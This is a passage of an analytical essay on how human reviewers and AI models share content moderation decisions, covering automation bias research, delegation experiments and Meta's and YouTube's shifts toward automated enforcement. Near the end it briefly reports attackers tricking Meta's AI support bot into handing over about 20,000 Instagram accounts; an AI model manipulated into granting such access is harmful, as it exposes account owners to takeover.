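*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) provides some evidence that automation bias is weaker when experts do realistic tasks. Of the studies it compared that looked for automation bias, nine found it and four didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave people with relevant expertise tasks unlike their real work. The other two used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias, and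 all four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

This striking pattern rests on very few studies, and the preprint's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present, and people rely more on advice when a task is hard. So the difference between crowd workers and experts may be partly due to the tasks they were given.

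Expertise also doesn't reliably protect people from wrong suggestions. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study, even the most experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. No patient's health depended on the radiologists' answers, and the pilots were in no danger of crashing, but a wish to get through the task faster would be an odd explanation for shutting down an engine in a flight simulator.

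Beck and colleagues tested whether a financial stake makes people more careful. They offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Participants may also have been doing their best already, in which case paying reviewers for accuracy won't help much with mistakes caused by a policy that is hard to apply.

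Professional moderators fall somewhere between experts and crowd workers. They know the platform's rules and do the task every day, as experts do. But their work is closer to crowd work in that they decide many short cases about strangers and may never learn which decisions were wrong. I expect the same person to be more careful with a few difficult appeals a day than with hundreds of routine flags.

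### What happens when moderators see advice?

Evidence from moderation itself is more limited. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people each read 70 disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform, and rate which side deserved support. Half decided alone, while the other half also saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, based on the verdicts of the platform's volunteer moderators.

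Li and colleagues then altered details that shouldn't decide a dispute. For example, they added a claim that the platform's rules supported one side, a link that led nowhere or an offer of compensation. Five of the ten kinds of alteration shifted people who judged alone towards the business. The supposed AI advice weakened four of these effects, apparently because it drew attention back to the substance of the dispute.

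But it strengthened the effect of citing a rule, and it gave the empty links an influence they hadn't had before. In an interview, one participant said the citations seemed more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although nobody had verified them. A simple count of accepted suggestions would miss this form of over-trust, in which the participant credited the system with a check it never made.

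The experiment can't show how often moderators follow wrong advice, because none of the suggestions was deliberately wrong. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 26, and few moderation decisions involve a customer and a restaurant. The statistics also need checking, because the paper prints the same test value, 4.375, for three different results, and that value doesn't match the effect sizes given for two of them.

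None of the experiments described here compared working moderators who were given deliberately wrong flags with colleagues who saw no flags. Without such a test, any figure for how often moderators copy a model's decisions is a guess based on other fields.

### Why people stop checking

Checking a recommendation takes effort and usually doesn't change the decision. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for hospital safety staff, lists the preference for the least demanding option as a basic cause of automation bias, one likely to matter more under heavy workloads and time pressure. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. For the students in the simulator, the competing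 task was the joystick. For a moderator, it might be a second queue or a productivity target.

Reviewers may rely on the model most in the cases that platforms send them. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely more on AI when the evidence is mixed than when the answer is obvious, and posts with middling scores tend to have mixed evidence. The two also warn that people who search through text, images or video get tired and may look only at what the AI has highlighted.

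Rare errors make checking feel even less worthwhile. Suppose a proper check takes 30 seconds. If the model is wrong in 30% of cases, the reviewer finds a mistake every 100 seconds on average. If it is wrong in 1.3% of cases, as it would be for bans at the 0.987 threshold calculated earlier, finding a mistake takes 38 minutes on average. Having a person confirm every permanent ban is still sensible, but this kind of review is the most likely to become a formality. Experiments may understate the problem because researchers include many errors to get enough data. In Dratsch and colleagues' main test, for example, 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

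Shared responsibility is another cause. Aviation Today compares it to the way people clap less loudly in a group than alone, with the computer as another member of the group. It also suggests that people defer to computers as they would to an authority. Adding a second human doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds. Ordering students to verify every instruction didn't significantly reduce errors either. Warning them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

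Small differences in effort can also affect decisions. When Beck and colleagues required participants to enter a correction before rejecting a figure, participants rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the requirement as harmful. A reviewer who can confirm a recommendation with one click but must write a reason to override it faces a similar choice several hundred times a day.

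### Three hundred wrong answers

Suppose a platform escalates 1,000 posts, and the model's suggested answer is wrong on 300 of them. Reviewers who don't see the model's answer judge 80% of those 300 posts correctly, compared with 40% for reviewers who do see it. To keep the example simple, both groups judge the other 700 correctly.

| | Judging alone | Shown the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors caught | 240 | 120 |
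| Model errors that stand | 60 | 180 |
| Agreement with the model | 76% | 88% |

The catch rates are invented. A platform could measure its own by hiding the model's answer on a random sample of cases and having a stronger panel establish the right verdicts. In reality, showing reviewers the model's answer would also prevent some mistakes on the 700 posts where it is right. It would reduce total errors only if it prevented more than 120 mistakes there, or about one for every six posts, because it adds 120 errors elsewhere.

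The last row of the table shows how a quality score can make over-reliance worse. If managers rate reviewers by how often they agree with the model, the second group looks better, although it makes three times as many mistakes. Reviewers who notice that overrides lower their score have a good reason to stop overriding. Comparing reviewers with each other is hardly safer if they have all seen the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues make this point about data labelling, where agreement between annotators can overstate quality for the same reason.

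For the same reason, a second reviewer helps less than it seems. If two reviewers judge each post without seeing the model's answer and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 12 of the 300 errors. If they see the model's answer, both miss 108, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their mistakes are probably related, since both saw the same wrong suggestion, and the number could be as high as 180.

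Copying also raises the reviewers' error rate over all 1,000 posts from 6% to 18%. With the starting costs used earlier, that narrows the range of scores worth reviewing from 0.11–0.89 to 0.23–0.77.

The 180 uncorrected errors also enter the training data as human decisions. Beck and colleagues cite research that found more systematic errors when annotators corrected a machine's suggestions than when they labelled from scratch. Unlike random mistakes, systematic errors don't average out over thousands of labels, so the next version of the model learns the previous version's mistakes.

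## How should people and models share a decision?

A platform can divide cases between the model and human reviewers, or it can show reviewers the model's recommendations and let them decide. It can also do both, by automating decisions on posts the model classifies with high confidence and showing reviewers its recommendations on the rest.

Reviewers tend to copy the mistakes in a model's advice, so the advice is worth showing only if it makes them more accurate than they are alone. If the platform is free to automate the decision, reviewers with advice should also be more accurate than the model alone. Many studies compare reviewers with advice only to reviewers without it.

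### A hundred experiments on working together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The researchers screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

The meta-analysis pooled 370 results from very different tasks by expressing each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

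| People with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

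People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. On tasks that involve choosing between fixed options, as moderation does, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two.

The third and fourth rows matter most for a platform. One experiment used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice about it.

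If that is right, a platform should compare reviewers with the model on the posts it escalates. A model more accurate than reviewers over all posts may be much less accurate on the doubtful ones, and its advice could help reviewers there. On a post with a well-calibrated score of 0.99, the reviewer has little to add and may overturn a correct verdict.

The meta-analysis doesn't prove that dividing the cases works better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 has a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the analysis only partly explains why. Signs of publication bias suggest that the gain of 0.64 for people with AI over people alone may be too high.

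Comparison with the "better of the two" is also slightly unfair, because when people and AI are about equally good, choosing the better one after seeing the results partly rewards luck. The results are also for systems from before mid-2023. Models have improved a great deal since then, which probably makes the fourth row the more common situation.

### How two good judges reach a worse verdict

Combining judgments is also hard for a mathematical reason. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that combine a probability from each party into a single verdict. It proves, roughly, that such a rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate party only if it always follows the same party.

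An invented example shows what can go wrong when a model and a reviewer share a decision. Each gives a probability that a post breaks the rule, and both are perfectly calibrated.

| Posts | Model's probability | Reviewer's probability | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8 |

In one example, a person and a model each make 18 mistakes in 120 posts when they decide alone. Following whichever is more confident results in 28 mistakes, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree.

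The platform could fix this by looking at past cases. It would find that posts on which the two disagree are always innocent, and a rule that left them up would make only eight mistakes. The theorem applies when nobody knows how the two sets of judgments relate, and collaboration often becomes possible with more structure. The theorem also allows an arrangement in which one party steps in only on "obvious" cases, although a probability close to 0 or 1 isn't enough to make a case obvious in this sense.

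Reviewers don't keep a mental tally of their past disagreements with a model. Alex Moehring, an economist who studies these systems, told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If a reviewer and a model both flag a post because of the same swear word, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Moehring suggests training people to reason about this overlap, or building AI that looks for information the person isn't already using.

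### How much does advice add?

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared the two designs in a fact-checking experiment. Participants from Prolific judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that grew with their accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its scores.

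To find out how often people are right at each probability the model gives, the first stage, in July 2024, had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements with that probability on the screen. Call the model's probability *x* and people's accuracy when they see it *V*(*x*). The system alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so it should automate a case when that number exceeds *V*(*x*) and otherwise ask a person.

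When the model's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the model. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the model. The best policy was to automate decisions in those two ranges and have people decide the cases in between, with the model's probability on the screen.

In September 2024, the second stage tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new people, who each judged eight statements under every policy. The times below are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

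| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| The model, always | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People, without the model's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with a rough three-level signal | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People, with the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The model if confident; otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The model if confident; otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

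The first row comes from the model's scores because it needs no participants. Dividing the cases between people and the system was more accurate than every policy in which people decided everything, and it took less than half the time. Once the system had decided the cases it was confident about, giving people advice on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. That is two more correct answers per 1,000 statements, for over an hour of extra work.

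Compared with full automation, the division without advice got 14 more statements right per 1,000 but took about four and a half hours of people's time, or 19 minutes for each extra correct answer. That might be worthwhile for permanent bans but not for spam. The rule for choosing the middle band doesn't count people's time, so a platform that does would automate more.

Participants did worse than the model on cases where it was confident, for two reasons. They made less effort, spending about 40% less time when the model was certain a statement was true than when it gave a 50% probability. But they also didn't follow the model closely enough, because they overrated their own findings and beliefs. Of the statements that people in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while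 correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1.

This finding and the evidence of automation bias can both be true, because the same person can check too little and then trust that hasty check too much. The form of the advice may also matter. These participants saw a probability, learned beforehand that it was calibrated and saw the right answer after every statement, whereas a moderator may see only "hate speech: remove".

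Professionals may err for a different reason. In an earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but they didn't overrate their own information. The researchers found that, unless people's mistakes in using the AI's advice can be corrected, the best design gives a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help.

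A revised version of the fact-checking paper, from August 2026, estimates what would change with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right on 86.4% of statements. If people made every decision with Sol's probability in front of them, they would be right on an estimated 83.0%, more than three points lower than Sol alone. The best division would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would improve on full automation by only 0.4 points. These estimates assume that people respond to Sol's probabilities as the 2024 participants did to GPT-4o's. The answer key also has errors. The team checked 20 of Sol's supposed mistakes and found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label.

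Moderation differs from this task in ways that favor keeping people involved. The statements in the task were politically neutral, nearly all had a definite answer, and both kinds of mistake counted equally. The AI's probabilities were also adjusted using the correct answers for the same collection of statements. A platform seldom has labels that reliable, and its model may be badly calibrated for a particular dialect or a new slang term. If the platform then automates the cases where the model is confident, nobody reviews the ones it gets wrong.

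### Writing rules for when to trust the model

Dividing cases by score can't prevent those mistakes, because the score itself is wrong. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) propose dividing cases by content instead. Before the system goes live, moderators look at the model's verdicts on real comments and write rules for where to trust it. One rule might be to report a comment if it contains a certain word and the model predicts that it is toxic. The model's verdicts on comments that match no rule have no effect, and those comments can go to a person or another model.

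Many volunteer moderators on Reddit already write cruder rules for a tool called AutoModerator, which can report every comment that contains a given word. Conditional delegation also uses a model to assess how the commenter used the word. For example, "you" was a productive rule on Wikipedia comments. The word is too common to report every comment that contains it, but the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses.

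Lai and colleagues tested the idea with 240 crowd workers. They used a model trained on 70,000 Wikipedia comments. Half the workers wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments and half for Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate. Within each half, one group wrote AutoModerator-style rules without AI, and the other three wrote delegation rules. Of those three, one saw only the model's verdicts, one also saw the words that triggered each verdict highlighted, and one saw all of this plus a list of the 15 words that triggered the model most often. Everyone had to write at least ten rules, which took about ten minutes.

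On both Wikipedia and Reddit, delegation gave higher precision than the model alone. On Wikipedia, even the model alone beat the simple word rules. On Reddit, delegation didn't beat the word rules, and for some slurs, reporting every comment that contained the word was more effective than using this model.

The result is encouraging because the workers weren't experts in moderation and had no accuracy figures for the model. But precision is easy to improve by acting on fewer comments. A platform could also do that by raising the threshold, although on Reddit even a threshold of 0.93 gave only 58% precision. The experiment didn't measure how many toxic comments no rule covered, which Lai and colleagues regard as less of a priority for volunteers who can't keep up anyway. That would be a serious gap for threats or child abuse.

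The method could be most useful for marking where not to trust a model. Moderators of a forum for a minority group could exclude posts with a reclaimed slur from automatic removal, however high the score. When Lai and colleagues deployed a version of their model on a Reddit forum, its moderators asked them to turn it off because of the false alarms. A few exclusions might have made it tolerable. Moderators can also build their own prejudices into the rules, so someone else should check them. The team needs to test the rules again whenever the model changes.

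### What should the review screen show?

Some posts still need a person's decision with a model involved. The platform then has to choose what the reviewer sees and when.

In the fact-checking experiment, hiding the model's probability lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and added almost four seconds per statement when people decided every case. When they decided only the uncertain cases, hiding it had no detectable effect on accuracy and saved time. A platform that already automates the cases where the model is confident can therefore hide the probability on the rest with little loss, and its reviewers' verdicts can then serve as an independent check on the model.

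Less precise advice is a possible compromise. The three-level signal worked as well as the exact probability, but it didn't make people try harder. Reviewers may need only "likely", "uncertain" or "unlikely".

Showing people a model's reasons has not reliably helped them catch more errors. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Daish and colleagues describe one experiment in which explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's help but no more accurate, and another in which explanations could make decisions less accurate. Carton, Mei and Resnick reached a similar conclusion about moderation in their 2020 paper, *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*.

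In the conditional delegation experiment, the list of trigger words helped people write rules faster but made the rules worse on Reddit. Many people copied a common swear word from the list, although it often appears in harmless Reddit comments. Any explanation that is easier to accept than to check carries this risk. An explanation that reviewers can verify in a few seconds might work better, such as the exact policy clause shown beside the words that supposedly break it, but none of these experiments tested one.

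Explanations can have other benefits, such as fairer decisions. But in the parole exercise by Daish and colleagues, the chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias improved fairness only marginally over balanced recommendations alone.

A reviewer can record a verdict before seeing the model's answer. If the reviewer may then change the verdict, the platform at least learns how often the advice changes verdicts and whether those changes are improvements. This takes longer because the reviewer has to take a second look and loses the time that relying on the advice would have saved, which was about 8% in the fact-checking experiment.

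Software could also combine the two judgments. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible combination of the model's probability and people's stated probabilities would have been 75.3% accurate. That is about two points better than letting people make every decision with the model's probability on screen, but hardly better than dividing the cases. Participants had already seen the model's probability, so this isn't a pure test of having people judge first. Reviewers who know that a formula will weigh their answers may also exaggerate to get the decision they want.

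When reviewers judge a post before seeing the model's answer, their disagreements with the model also show where a second opinion is most useful. Suppose a model is right on 700 of 1,000 escalated posts, and reviewers who can't see its answer are right 80% of the time on every kind of post. With one reviewer per post, reviewers make 200 mistakes. If the platform instead adds a second reviewer only when the first disagrees with the model, and then takes the majority of the three verdicts, 380 posts need a second review. This reduces mistakes to 136, about a third fewer, and requires 38% more reviews.

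By contrast, a majority vote of three human reviewers on every post would reduce the mistakes to 104, but would take more than twice as many reviews, even if the third saw only the posts on which the first two disagreed. All these figures assume that the mistakes are unrelated. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, or both misread the same dialect, the gain shrinks. The 60 posts that both the model and the first reviewer get wrong never reach a second reviewer.

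A system can delay its suggestion, or keep the "confirm" button inactive for a few seconds, so the reviewer has to think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that devices of this type, called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance on AI.

If each case takes 30 seconds and a pause adds ten that reviewers can't use for reading, they get through a quarter fewer cases. A team that normally handles 1,000 posts an hour would handle 750, so if 900 arrived each hour, the pause would create a permanent backlog. It makes more sense to reserve pauses for a few serious actions, such as account bans, or for cases in which a reviewer is about to confirm a removal after two seconds.

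### Test cases, pay and targets

Changes to the screen may not help much if reviewers almost never find an error. A platform can therefore plant test cases, which are posts with a known answer and a deliberately wrong suggestion. Airports could justify this as a test of attention, but for moderators it also makes checking more likely to turn up an error. In the earlier example of account bans, a reviewer found an error every 38 minutes at best. If one case in 20 were planted, there would be an error to find about every eight minutes, and the planted cases would take up 5% of reviewers' time.

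Planted cases also measure how well each reviewer resists wrong advice, which the platform can't learn from ordinary work without rechecking it. A reviewer who handles 400 cases a day would see 20 planted ones. After 50 planted cases, the platform could tell someone who catches 80% of wrong suggestions from someone who catches 40%. The planted cases have to look like real posts, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and relax the rest of the time. Some also have to come with correct suggestions, or reviewers could pass by rejecting the suggestion whenever a case looks like a test.

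It is less clear that feedback from such tests would make people better. In the fact-checking experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every statement, and over 30 or 40 statements they got faster but hardly more accurate. Months of practice or feedback that points out a pattern, such as "you usually overrule the model on satire, and you are usually wrong", might do more.

Paying for accuracy has a similar weakness, because people can't correct mistakes they don't know they are making. The fact-checkers earned money for each correct answer and were still overconfident, and the bonus that Beck and colleagues offered had no meaningful effect. Neither experiment tested relaxing a speed target, which may matter more to moderators. A reviewer with a quota has a reason to accept suggestions even when a careful check would improve the decision, and a small accuracy bonus won't outweigh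 the fear of losing the job.

Platforms can measure a reviewer's speed every hour, but measuring accuracy takes much longer. Suppose a stronger panel re-examines 2% of a reviewer's 400 daily cases, or eight a day. Telling a 15% error rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence takes about 300 such checks, or more than seven weeks of work. A manager who wants to hold reviewers accountable for accuracy has to pay for more checks or wait longer before judging anyone. Until the results are in, the manager will see only speed figures, so it would help to remove individual speed rankings and set the workload for the whole team.

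## What happened when platforms gave models more of the decisions?

Most of the evidence on decisions shared between people and models comes from experiments with a few thousand crowd workers or a few dozen professionals. Large platforms have made much bigger changes to their own moderation and published some figures from before and after, but these are hard to interpret because each company changed several things at once.

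### YouTube sends its reviewers home

In March 2020, as Covid-19 emptied its review offices, YouTube let its software remove many videos that a person would normally have checked first. It warned creators that it would take down some videos by mistake. For videos that nobody had reviewed, it mostly withheld strikes, the penalties that can eventually cost a creator the whole channel. YouTube's own figures for the quarters before and after are roughly as follows:

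| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated per 1,000 removed | 7 | 14 |

Creators appealed a little under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. A larger share of removals was therefore probably wrong in the second quarter. The size of the increase is hard to estimate because creators who had received no strike had less reason to appeal unless they were sure of their case.

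The missing reviewers explain only part of this. YouTube said it could have limited its software to decisions where it was about as accurate as people, but that would have left more harmful videos up. It chose to remove more videos instead, especially for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The cost rule would predict a similar increase. Without reviewers, the software has to either remove or leave up every post in the review band, and if the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for removal falls from 0.90 to 0.50. YouTube lost its reviewers and lowered its standard of accuracy at the same time, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed. The pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded.

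Removals fell to about 7.9 million in the next quarter, and in September YouTube told the Financial Times that it was giving more decisions back to people. The episode is fairly good evidence that YouTube's software in 2020 made more mistakes when it removed videos more broadly and nobody checked the results. It is weak evidence about the error rates of today's models, which work very differently.

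### Meta demands more confidence

In January 2025, Meta went in the other direction and, in one sense, gave its models fewer decisions. It required higher confidence before an automatic removal, and it stopped searching proactively for many less severe violations, waiting instead for users to report them. Its software kept scanning for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams.

That May, Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Meanwhile, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook (its share of all content views) rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed both increases to people sharing more of such content, and said its efforts to make fewer mistakes also contributed to the rise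 in violent and graphic content.

A platform that removes half as many posts at the same precision halves its wrongful removals without any improvement in judgment, but more violations stay up. Violent content rose from six or seven views in 10,000 to nine, an increase of about 30% to 50%.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025, which Meta attributes to adjustments in its proactive detection. If that's right, how extensively the software searches for this content affects how much of it people see. Even after the fall, prevalence was well above its level in early 2025.

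The increase in violent content after January 2025 should be interpreted cautiously, because an equally large increase in the same report may reflect a change in measurement. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this to improved reviewer training and review workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples used to measure prevalence. Users may therefore have seen no more nudity than before.

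Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports, so its measurement method will change at the same time as its moderation system. Unless it publishes both the old and new measurements for a while, outsiders will not be able to tell whether a fall in prevalence comes from better enforcement or from a model that labels the samples differently.

Outside counts suggest a much worse situation than Meta's figures do. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's figures, because prevalence covers only content that Meta's rules prohibit, and the company relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025. Comments that the new rules allow do not count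 toward prevalence, even if many people find them hateful.

The rule change also makes it hard to tell what effect the higher threshold had. Under looser rules, a platform will remove fewer posts, and fewer of the posts it leaves up will count as missed violations, even if it doesn't change its models.

### Language models take over reviews

By May 2025, Meta was claiming that LLMs did better than people in some policy areas, according to WYSU (2025), a US public radio station. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement "over the next few years", and that it would rely less on outside contractors.

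Meta supported the plan with results from early tests. The systems found 5,000 attempts a day to scam people out of their login details, none of which a review team had caught. They helped reduce user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. In one case, AI stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer. In another, it identified a fake shop by its copied logo, low prices and suspicious web address. When Meta tested that system more broadly, views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

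Software should do well on most of these tasks. A model can check a login location against a password change in far more accounts than people could, and whether an account belongs to a celebrity is usually a matter of fact. None of the published results covers satire, insults or political speech, where people often disagree about what the rule means. The 7% figure, the only one Meta attributes to broader testing, is much less impressive than the others.

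Meta said it would deploy the new systems only after they had consistently outperformed its current methods. Infobae, an Argentine news site, notes that Meta's Transparency Center has a stricter version, which requires the technology to do so across all tests. If "current methods" include contractors who have a few seconds per case and a quota to meet, the model has to outperform only the reviewers Meta chose to pay for. The condition also becomes easier to satisfy if layoffs make human review worse.

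Under Meta's plan, people would still design, train and evaluate the systems and make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The models would take on repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas where offenders constantly change their tactics, such as drug sales and scams.

Meta's announcement also covered a support assistant that can reset passwords and change profile settings. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by June, attackers had tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. This isn't content moderation, but it shows why an average error rate from ordinary cases can mislead, because people who discover how to fool a model can repeat the trick thousands of times before anyone stops them.

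### Half of what?

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a June 2026 Financial Times report that LLMs had replaced people for roughly half of all review requests at Meta, and that the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to quality.

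The Decoder's summary of this report dates the 50% figure to 2025, while Hutchinson's presents it as current in June 2026. If The Decoder is right, LLMs were already handling half of the requests before Meta announced its condition for deploying them more widely. Hutchinson also omits that the figure covers only "some content types", and his headline applies it to staff instead of review requests.

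When a model takes over the easiest requests, the reviewers' workload falls by a smaller proportion than the number of requests. Suppose reviewers receive 100 requests that take 30 seconds each on average, and the model takes over the 50 easiest, which need only ten seconds each. The reviewers' total work falls from 3,000 seconds to 2,500, or by a sixth, although they receive half as many requests. If the company cuts the team by half, the remaining reviewers have less time for each of the harder cases.

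According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta's training data included past decisions on appeals by the reviewers its models are replacing. With fewer reviewers, the company gets fewer new decisions to train its models on.

Contractors seem to have lost the most work so far. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied Meta's reviewers, and The Decoder reports layoffs, especially among external contractors. None of these reports gives the total number of reviewers laid off.

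Meta was also planning to shrink teams throughout the company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* quotes Reuters on an internal project under which many teams would lose 60% of their people through layoffs and transfers. So even if a moderation team shrank, we can't assume Meta first tested whether a model could do that team's work.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

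Since June, Meta has defended the change by claiming that its LLM-based systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more actual violations.

Employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian in November 2026 gave a very different account. According to Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they described "skeleton teams" and a system that often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Dupré reports that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae reports that some have shrunk to a half or a third.

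Both sides could be right. Suppose reviewers make mistakes in 5% of 100,000 decisions, whatever the language, and the LLM makes 13% fewer overall:

| | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | LLM's mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 90,000 | 4,500 | 3,600 | −20% |
| Other languages | 10,000 | 500 | 750 | +50% |
| All languages | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,350 | −13% |

An employee who works on one of the smaller languages would see that the system had become much worse, even though Meta's average would still be correct. The numbers are invented, but Meta could show whether this has happened by publishing its results for each language. In March it said only that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. That doesn't show how well they work in each language.

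The LLM's error rate is 13% lower than the reviewers', but it makes more mistakes in total once it decides 15% more cases than they did. According to Infobae, the employees also said that AI works so much faster than people that each failure affects more users. Meta had a small example of this in late 2025, when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". Meta estimates that its wrongful removals normally amount to less than 0.1% of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram.

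Meta hasn't published enough about the tests for anyone to judge the 13%. Infobae points out that the accounts of the tests it consulted don't explain how Meta ran them, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that nobody has verified the results independently. Several other details would change what the figure means:

- "Fewer mistakes" might mean wrongful removals only, or missed violations as well. Meta's phrase is fewer mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which suggests the first but could be either.
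- Someone had to decide the right answer in each test case. If this was a panel of experienced staff with plenty of time, the comparison is meaningful. If it was the majority of ordinary reviewers, a model trained on such reviewers' decisions has an advantage over any individual among them.
- The cases might be a random sample of posts or only the doubtful ones that normally go to reviewers, where a model's advantage may disappear.
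- The reviewers might have worked under their usual time limits, and they might have seen the older classifier's suggestion before they decided.

It is also unclear which model Meta tested. According to The Decoder, the company had been using Google's Gemini but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Results for one may not apply to the other. In November, Meta attributed the 13% and the 10% to its "latest tests", but it had given the same figures in June. Either Meta repeated the tests and got identical results, or it was quoting the old ones.

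The employees' accounts also have limits. They come from an unknown number of people, some of whom may be worried about their jobs, and staff who handle complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong. The accounts are still good evidence that users and even insiders find it hard to reach anyone who can correct a mistake. But the layoffs alone could have caused that problem, since wrongly banned users would also have struggled to find help if Meta had cut the same teams and kept its old classifiers.

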